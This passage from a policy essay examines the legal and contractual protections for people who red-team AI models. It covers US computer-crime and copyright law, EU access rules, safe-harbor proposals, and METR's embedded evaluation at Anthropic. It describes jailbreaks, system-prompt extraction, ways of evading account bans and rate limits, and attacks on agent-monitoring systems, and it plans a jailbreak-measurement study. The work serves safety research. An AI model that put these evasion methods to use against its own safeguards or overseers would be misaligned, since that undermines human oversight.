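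The Supreme Court interpreted the CFAA the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, whatever his motives.

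A red teamer with a valid account is in a similar position. She is allowed to send text to the model, and the lab objects to what she writes and her reasons for writing it. A jailbreak that makes the model produce insults probably doesn't take her into a forbidden part of the lab's computers. She would be less safe legally if her prompt exposed another customer's conversations or the model's hidden instructions, because those look more like files that are off limits.

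In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether a contract can too. An earlier ruling went against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the company had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter, though breaking Facebook's terms alone wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, so a researcher who opens a new account after one of them has explicitly told her to stay away takes a bigger legal risk than one who breaks a rule for the first time.

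### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. The department also ruled out charges based only on breaking the terms of a web service open to the public, and gave fictional accounts on hiring sites as an example.

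The second promise may help AI researchers more than the first, because it doesn't depend on whether their work counts as security research. Testing whether a model leaks private data probably counts, but testing whether it gives women worse career advice may not. Both kinds of researcher lose much of the second promise's protection once they have received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter, because the department then treats them as no longer authorised.

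The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. A later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded the Ninth Circuit in April 2022 that it probably wasn't breaking the CFAA. A trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

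Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers also tend to overlook the risk of breaking fraud law. They discovered this risk while planning to test online age checks. They had designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but they would still have had to give the systems false information. They say deception is also common in AI testing, where researchers may use invented identities or misleading prompts. Federal wire fraud involves a scheme to obtain money or property, so it is a poor fit for a red teamer who pays for every token, but a much better fit for someone who invents a company to obtain free research credits.

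Some European governments are considering laws to protect security researchers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, reports that Latvia began consulting in July on whether to expressly permit researchers to probe the systems of organisations covered by its cybersecurity law. How much such laws help depends on who qualifies. According to the newsletter, the defence proposed in Britain's reform of its Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers.

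### The request for an AI exemption

In the rulemaking that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a section 1201 exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records support from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and has since published a framework for AI research; two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy; and a group of academics that included Longpre. These supporters wanted the exemption to also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as synthetic sexual images and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

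The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app developers), the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. None was an AI lab. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would cover disc players and televisions. The copyright owners argued that supporters hadn't identified any lock that researchers needed to break, and that the real problem was terms of service.

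The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. In October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption, although she thought the research was valuable and probably fair use, which doesn't infringe copyright. Researchers had described three barriers on AI companies' services and ways of getting past them, and she concluded that these methods probably didn't violate section 1201.

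| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements and bans | Opening a new account or using a colleague's | Most trial courts have held that logging in with valid details isn't circumvention, even without permission |
| Rate limits | Waiting and retrying, changing internet address, or opening another account | The limit requires users to slow down, unlike a lock that opens when someone enters a password |
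| Filters and safety training | Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning | Countless ordinary prompts already get through, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

Hacking into the login system itself would be different, because a password check is a standard example of an access control. The Register also stressed that she wasn't approving of ban evasion, only saying that section 1201 doesn't forbid it.

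Her other reason was that an exemption wouldn't have restored anyone's access. The supporters had cited *Masterkey*, which tested jailbreaks on several chatbots. The researchers ran only a limited experiment on Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, partly because repeated failed attempts got accounts suspended. This is good evidence that bans restrict safety research, but the researchers didn't say that fear of copyright law had held them back. The example of Southen's bans from Midjourney had the same problem. He opened two more accounts and finished his project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201.

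The supporters also argued that legal uncertainty was deterring researchers. In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council and the academics cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The Register looked for at least one concrete example of a project dropped because of section 1201 and found none. That standard is hard to meet because people seldom record the tests they decide against, but it comes from Congress, which requires petitioners to show by the weight of the evidence that the ban on circumvention is causing the harm (Federal Register, 2024).

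The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported protecting the research. It accepted most of the Register's legal analysis but disagreed about jailbreaks that extract hidden instructions a developer trained its model not to reveal. NTIA thought that using one may well circumvent an access control. The Register replied that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, probably wasn't covered by the ban on circumvention. A researcher who plans to extract a system prompt therefore has less legal assurance than one who tests whether a model will write a phishing email.

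NTIA also suggested reading the existing security exemption broadly enough to cover some AI research, reasoning that a biased output is a kind of security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. The exemption would have helped little anyway, because it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and a researcher who tests a closed model on the lab's servers without permission has neither.

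The Register said she would have had serious reservations about dropping that requirement and letting people bypass controls on servers they have no legal right to use, given the risk of abuse and the cost of running the models. Every prompt uses the lab's computing capacity, whereas a security researcher who takes apart her own router costs the manufacturer nothing. The cost objection is much stronger for free accounts than for API customers, who pay for what they use.

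The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision wasn't a judgment on the merits of the research.

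Some on the losing side were fairly pleased with the ruling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because the Office had said that common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* agreed that the ruling reduced legal risk but said it fell short of full protection.

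Both reactions seem right. Boucher's fear about opening a second account now looks poorly founded, and an exemption might have made matters worse by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. But a judge could still disagree with the Office, which based its findings on a record it called thin. Companies also still bring section 1201 claims against automated access. Google, for example, sued SerpApi, which uses software to collect Google's search results and sells access to them. Techdirt reported that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it.

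### The 2027 rulemaking

The Register invited AI researchers to petition again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their research. Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the proposals into ten classes, and the first comments on them are due on 7 December (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

It isn't clear whether anyone has revived the AI request. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but nothing on AI research. It covers only some of the ten classes, so there may still be one for AI research. If there isn't, AI researchers will probably have to wait for the round that ends in 2030.

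The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption, for which there were four petitions, according to *Policy Pulse*. Renewal will help people who study AI software on their own machines. But even if an AI petition succeeded, labs could still suspend the accounts of the researchers it protected.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

A 2021 dispute shows how little these laws help when a company bans researchers from its platform. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University were studying political advertising on Facebook. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of the information about how advertisers chose their audiences. The researchers wrote a browser extension, Ad Observer, that collected the ads its users saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. Thousands of volunteers installed it.

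In October 2020, Facebook demanded that Edelson and her colleagues stop collecting data because its terms forbade automated collection. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and their access to its research tools. Edelson said this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project.

Facebook argued that it was protecting people's privacy, and the concern had some basis. Three years earlier, the public had learned that a researcher's quiz app had harvested the data of tens of millions of users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But the researchers said they collected ads, not their volunteers' private posts, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had examined the extension and recommended it. Facebook also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency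 publicly replied that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts two months after *Van Buren*, and the ruling made no difference because Facebook could do this without going to court. An AI lab has the same power, and its position is stronger in one respect, because volunteers can't replace all the work a banned researcher would do. Facebook hadn't banned the volunteers, so their browsers could still collect ads. Volunteers could donate their chatbot conversations in much the same way, which would show how the app treats ordinary users. But for red teaming or a benchmark run, the researcher has to choose the prompts and send them herself.

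### Vetted access under European law

The European Union has gone further than the United States, because Article 40 of its Digital Services Act obliges companies to give researchers access. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are two routes:

1. For data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, researchers apply to the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.
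2. For non-public data, they apply to the national regulator where the platform is established, which is often Ireland's. They must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

In both cases the research must concern what the law calls systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or children. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change an order for non-public data. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

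Implementation has been slow. The law has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, but researchers couldn't use the second route until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Disputes over the first route came sooner. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One breach was that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. X challenged the fine in court in February 2026.

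The X decision matters for AI because a regulator penalised a company partly for the terms of service it applied to researchers, which didn't happen in any of the American precedents. But the fine came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, which is too late to help a study with a one-year grant.

Article 40 doesn't cover AI models themselves. A chatbot's search feature could qualify as a very large search engine if it has enough users, but it's unclear whether that would give anyone rights over the API. The law is also designed to provide access to records that a platform already has, so it could be a good template for access to a lab's ban statistics or classifier logs. But safety testers usually need the lab to run new computations for them, sometimes with safeguards off, so a similar law for AI would have to specify who pays and which safeguards a regulator may order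 a lab to lift.

### Contracts that forbid publishing benchmarks

Database companies suppressed unwelcome results more directly, through their licences. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped develop a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get him fired. The company then added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors copied the term, which is still known as a DeWitt clause. As a result, academic papers on databases have often hidden the names of commercial products, which makes replication harder because readers can't tell which product to test.

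In 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates over a similar restriction. The company, which sold McAfee antivirus software, had told customers that they couldn't publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. When the magazine Network World published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall in 1999, Network Associates cited this rule and demanded a retraction.

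A New York judge ruled for the state in January 2003 and barred the company from using that language. She found the wording deceptive because it listed the restrictions under the phrase "rules and regulations", which could make customers think the government had imposed them. The licence agreement itself didn't contain the restrictions. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a clearly worded DeWitt clause in an ordinary contract is illegal, and such clauses remained in use.

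A later federal law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, gives individuals broader protection. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop people from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they bought. It protects individuals who had no real chance to negotiate the contract. A student who tests an AI app under its consumer terms seems to qualify, but it is less clear that a university with an API contract does. The Act doesn't require a company to keep serving someone who has written a bad review.

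Some vendors have given up these restrictions voluntarily. Databricks, a data company, dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021, and its rival Snowflake soon did the same. Amazon's cloud contract lets customers publish benchmarks as long as they include everything others need to replicate them and let Amazon benchmark their products in return. The replication condition would be useful for AI. If it applied to the labs as well, they would have to publish the harness and settings behind their own scores.

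Anthropic's API terms don't contain a DeWitt clause, and an outsider who replicates a coding score can publish the result. DeWitt clauses more closely resemble the individually negotiated contracts that let developers influence what outside assessors publish. The 2016 Act doesn't cover negotiated terms, and the Network Associates ruling offers little help against a restriction that both sides understood when they signed.

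### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

Most of these protections assume that the flaw is a bug the company can fix. A researcher reports the bug privately and gives the company time, often 90 days, to release a fix before she publishes. This works because an engineer can usually find the faulty code and change it, and a test can then confirm that the attack no longer works.

A model's weakness seldom comes from a single faulty line of code. If a role-playing prompt gets a model to explain how to make a poison, the company can train it to refuse that prompt, but a different story may still work. Further training can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The flaw may therefore be only partly fixed when the 90 days end, and the researcher has to decide whether to publish a method that still works. Labs have a better argument for delaying publication than most software companies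 do, but they could also use it to justify indefinite secrecy, because a lab can nearly always say it needs more time.

Unlike many software makers, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once by putting a new classifier in front of the model, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in July 2026. A developer that has released a model's weights can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded.

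Deciding whom to tell is also harder, because some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. Reporting to one company may leave the others exposed, but reporting to all of them increases the chance of a leak.

Measuring how often a model fails also takes more evidence than proving that a program has a security hole. One working exploit is enough to prove the hole, but measuring a failure rate requires many answers from the model, some of which may themselves be harmful. Some software companies' disclosure policies protect researchers only if they use the fewest requests needed to demonstrate a flaw. A similar rule for AI models could prevent researchers from collecting the sample they need.

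## Safe harbors and vetted access for AI researchers

The protections that security researchers won from courts and governments do little to stop an AI lab from closing a researcher's account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to address this by publicly promising not to sue researchers who follow stated rules (a legal safe harbor) and not to penalise their accounts (a technical safe harbor). With vetted access, the lab instead chooses particular people or organisations and gives them more access than its ordinary customers get.

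### What the two promises would cover

Under the legal promise, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA's ban on circumvention, and waive the parts of its own terms that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil claims, because a company can't excuse a crime. Knowingly making an image generator produce certain content can be illegal in some countries, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address that problem by statute or through policies like the Justice Department's.

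Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It couldn't restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also arrange prompt, independent reviews of research proposals, let researchers appeal suspensions through a transparent process, and reinstate those it had penalised by mistake.

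In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had put in scope, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across someone's confidential data would have to stop testing, report it and delete her copies. Within those rules, researchers could investigate any behaviour the usage policy forbids, a much broader category than the security bugs that most companies' existing safe harbors covered.

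The protection a safe harbor offers depends largely on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their existing safe harbors. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was removing this discretion. A lab that keeps it can promise not to sue good-faith researchers and then decide that someone who published an embarrassing paper acted in bad faith.

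Neither promise requires a lab to switch off its classifiers. A protected researcher could keep sending forbidden requests without losing her account, but she might still get refusals or a weaker model's answers.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before it was published. After reading an early draft, the company extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained ambiguous.

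### How a lab could recognise a genuine researcher

Attackers can pose as testers, as some of Claude's misusers have done, but Longpre and colleagues reasonably answer that this wouldn't shield them from lawsuits. The protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. An extortionist who copied a company's data has broken the rules, so the company could still sue him whatever he called himself.

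The reply is less convincing for suspensions, because a lab often suspends an account to stop ongoing harm. If the lab had to investigate first, an attacker could gain several days by claiming to be a researcher. The proposal therefore offers two ways to identify researchers.

One proposal is for a trusted third party, such as a university, a government body or a nonprofit, to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, decide which researchers could use them, and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Longpre and colleagues suggested a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which companies already give researchers computing credits. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

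Advance approval lets a lab know whose traffic it is seeing, but it also creates keys worth stealing. METR is a nonprofit that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Updates* records that attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Universities with less security experience would probably lose keys too. A lab could limit the damage by capping spending on each key and questioning sudden changes in its use.

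Making universities answer for misuse could also make them too cautious. If the whole university could lose access because of one student's mistake, its lawyers may refuse to allow the red teaming that the scheme is meant to permit.

The other option is to review cases after a suspension. The lab could still suspend a suspicious account at once, but it would then have to explain the decision and preferably let outsiders review it. This suits researchers without an institution to vouch for them, but it works only if the review is quick. Anthropic gets so many appeals that researchers would need a separate queue with a deadline. Otherwise, a suspension could outlast the study.

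Labs can also object that vetting is expensive. If 5,000 researchers applied in a year and each application took two hours to check, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees, which a leading lab could easily afford. Monitoring the researchers afterwards would cost more. The expense could justify a waiting list or a limit on places, but not leaving applicants without an answer, which Longpre and colleagues said was common in 2024. They thought labs had assigned too few staff to the job and had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

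### Two proposals from January 2026

HackerOne (2026) wrote standard legal safe-harbor text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports them if a third party makes a claim against them. The text covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a start-up that builds a product on Claude couldn't use it to authorise attacks on Claude itself.

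HackerOne doesn't list keeping accounts open among these commitments. The exemptions from the terms might help, because a lab would struggle to justify banning someone for work it had authorised. But an automated system could still ban a researcher before anyone noticed that the work was authorised. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. It did name Anthropic as a customer, so Anthropic could adopt the framework, but this doesn't show that it has.

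Brundage and colleagues recommended "targeted safe harbors" for safety research and auditing, addressing governments as well as labs. The protection would depend on following established best practices. It would also have to avoid a "liability gap", presumably meaning a situation where no one is responsible if a careless test hurts people.

They also proposed a tiered accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one for financial auditors in the United States. Accreditation would make it much harder to pose as an auditor, but it would be less help to someone like Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, because he had no auditing practice to accredit. A lab could solve this by requiring accreditation only for access to confidential information and protecting everyone else on the basis of their conduct.

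### What the European code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to models advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed only this chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

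Measure 3.5 concerns models that are already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" what the Code calls "adequate free access" to three things:

1. the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned
2. that version's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, if this is available
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk.

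The third item could be especially valuable because it would let outsiders compare a model with and without its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A signatory doesn't have to provide any of this for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

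1. They don't intentionally disrupt the service, unless they have permission.
2. They don't intentionally access or use people's confidential data unlawfully, and they limit, protect and delete any they do access.
3. They don't intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

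That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, except in cases such as a finding that would materially increase the risk if it became public. The exception is reasonable for a jailbreak that still works, but a company could also use it as an excuse for delay, since it can often argue that publishing a weakness increases risk.

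Closing a researcher's account because she published an unwelcome result would surely count as technical retaliation. It is less clear whether a ban would count if an automated system imposed it after misreading her test prompts. The word "retaliation" suggests a deliberate response, but the Code forbids retaliation "as a consequence of their testing", and such a ban would be a consequence of the testing.

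Appendix 3.5 requires companies to use outside evaluators as well as their own staff for the full risk assessment they must carry out before releasing a model. A company is exempt if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched early and still can't find anybody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

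To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. She must also agree to protect any commercial secrets she needs to see. She doesn't need a university post. The Code's general guidance for evaluation teams lists a PhD, equivalent experience or three years of relevant work as acceptable qualifications. Under the guidance, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies should provide enough computing capacity for repeat runs.

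The appendix also forbids companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's prompts and answers without permission. Measure 3.5 is looser. It lets a company store results to assess and reduce risk, but not train on them without permission. The stricter rule would address most of the ARC Prize Foundation's concern about its private puzzles.

The Code's main weakness is that it requires an "adequate" number of evaluators but sets no minimum. The company also chooses the evaluators, and the ban on retaliation seems to protect only them, so a student who tests a model through her own account probably can't rely on it. The chapter concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Companies must look for other systemic risks, but a researcher testing whether a model gives women worse career advice may find that no company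 offers access for that.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What it protects | Does it cover suspension? | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Companies that make the promises | Good-faith research on any flaw | Yes | OpenAI, in part and only the legal half |
| HackerOne | Companies that adopt the text | Good-faith research on their own AI systems | Not expressly | No company named at launch |
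| Brundage and colleagues | Nobody, until a government or lab acts on it | Research and auditing that follow best practice | Depends on how it is written | It is a recommendation, not a text to sign |
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Signatories with the most advanced models | Testing and publication by chosen evaluators | Probably, as "technical retaliation" | Most leading Western labs, but not Meta |

### The access that labs already offer

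Labs already have several kinds of programme for outsiders, but most solve only one part of the problem. Research credits pay for tokens, which helps a student who can't afford a large run, but they don't by themselves authorise her to jailbreak the model.

In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties, but according to Longpre and colleagues, their legal protection was mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Bounties suit someone who has found one working jailbreak but offer nothing to someone who makes 10,000 attempts that all fail, although the public would benefit from knowing that result too.

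Verification programmes loosen a model's safeguards for approved users. Anthropic, for example, offers verification for security research and the life sciences, and OpenAI offers it for defensive security work. These programmes mainly serve people who use a model as a tool, such as to find flaws in a hospital's software, and approval doesn't automatically include permission to attack the model itself. Researchers can also lose their approval, as some in OpenAI's programme did in August.

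Government testers have more influence than a university group, and Anthropic can relax its rules for some of them. They can also publish what they find, as UK AISI did with its attack on classifiers. But UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's Code point out. If a lab refused to show it an unreleased model, UK AISI could not cite a rule requiring the lab to do so.

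A few outside organisations get much more access than any of these programmes allow. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which the public learned of only because the labs had let outsiders in.

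In October, Anthropic went further by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

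### What METR learned at Anthropic and what it could publish

In its largest published investigation of this kind, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it provided free tokens, most of which METR used to analyse the data.

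The data included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that roughly 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

No customer could have reached that conclusion through the API, even with more requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace. Adding the scores of internal models makes that explanation hard to believe. The access therefore changed the answer to a question that matters to the public.

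But readers can't see most of the reasons for METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

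METR's main calculation, which uses an index of benchmark scores, puts the recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone with only these published figures could reasonably think that the rate had barely risen or that it had nearly tripled. METR also had unpublished evidence, but it acknowledges that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations too.

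Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. A government deciding whether to intervene would particularly want to know about them. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

Anthropic's reason is good in principle, because a detailed account of how a lab trains models faster would help its rivals, including any that care less about safety. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

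METR negotiated some protection for its readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic also can't veto the conclusions METR reaches under the October arrangement. These terms are much better than a contract that hides both the evidence and its removal.

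METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

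Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a check on Anthropic. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with ties like these would probably have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

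METR's published criticism is a fairly good answer to the first point, and so is its funding, because it is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But the labs give it free tokens and access, and it couldn't do this kind of work if they withdrew that access. This dependence could make METR more cautious in ways that readers would never see.

Gyges's point about revocation remains unanswered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove those supervisors, but Anthropic could end METR's access if it was willing to accept the bad publicity.

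Vetted access also doesn't produce a replication. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If METR misread a chart that Anthropic then removed from the report, no other researcher could find the mistake. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having a second evaluator analyze the same data independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest another partial remedy, which is to publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

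They also warn against expecting too much from audits at present. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible. METR's later access at Anthropic was probably deeper than they had in mind for the first level, but METR still had to work largely from data that Anthropic supplied.

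### One study under three sets of rules

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how often 20 published jailbreaks get a Claude model to write code for breaking into computers. She writes 500 requests for such code and pairs each with every jailbreak, making 10,000 prompts. If each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, the study costs at most $440 on Fable 5.2. That fits within Anthropic's lowest standard spending cap, so neither money nor rate limits will stop her. She uses the API in her own name, with fallback off.

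Without protection, a researcher has to ask Anthropic for authorisation or break its terms. She may get no reply, as Feffer and colleagues found when they wrote to several companies. If she goes ahead without authorisation, Anthropic may suspend her account before she finishes.

Suppose that happens after 1,000 prompts, none of which worked. If she sent them one jailbreak at a time, she has tested two of the twenty. She can be 95% confident that those two succeed less than about 0.3% of the time on average, but she knows nothing about the other eighteen. If she shuffled the prompts first, she has about 50 attempts with each jailbreak, enough to rule out success rates above about 6%. Shuffling is a sensible precaution for anyone who might lose access, but she still couldn't finish the study on another account, because Anthropic's rules prohibit evading bans.

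Under a technical safe harbor, her university could vouch for her in advance, or she could appeal after the suspension and show the reviewers her written plan. Either way, she completes all 10,000 prompts. Suppose the classifiers stop 9,600 of them and the model gives working attack code for 20 of the other 400. She learns that the product as a whole failed 0.2% of the time, the figure someone worried about ordinary attackers most needs. She reports the 20 successes and waits up to 90 days before publishing the details.

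She still doesn't know what the model would have done with the 9,600 prompts it never answered. It might have refused them all or complied with every one. She can't reliably estimate this from the 5% success rate on the prompts that got through, because the classifiers didn't block prompts at random.

If Anthropic gave a researcher vetted access to the model without its classifiers, she could learn whether the classifiers or the model's own training provided most of the protection. If the model then complied with 3,000 of the 10,000 prompts, the classifiers had been blocking most of the harmful responses, and a new way past them would be dangerous. If it complied with only 25, most of the protection came from training. The two cases call for different precautions, and she couldn't tell which was true under a safe harbor that left the classifiers on.

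In exchange, the student needs Anthropic's approval before she starts, and the company may reasonably hesitate to give a student a model that will write attack code. It could ask her to work on its computers, record everything she does, and ask to review her paper. If she were an evaluator under the EU Code, Anthropic could normally delay her for no more than 30 business days. Otherwise the limit would be whatever she had agreed to.

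She could therefore measure the public product under a safe harbor and apply for vetted access only to test a sample of the blocked prompts. A random sample of 500 would be enough to distinguish 30% compliance from almost none, and Anthropic would have to trust her with much less access.

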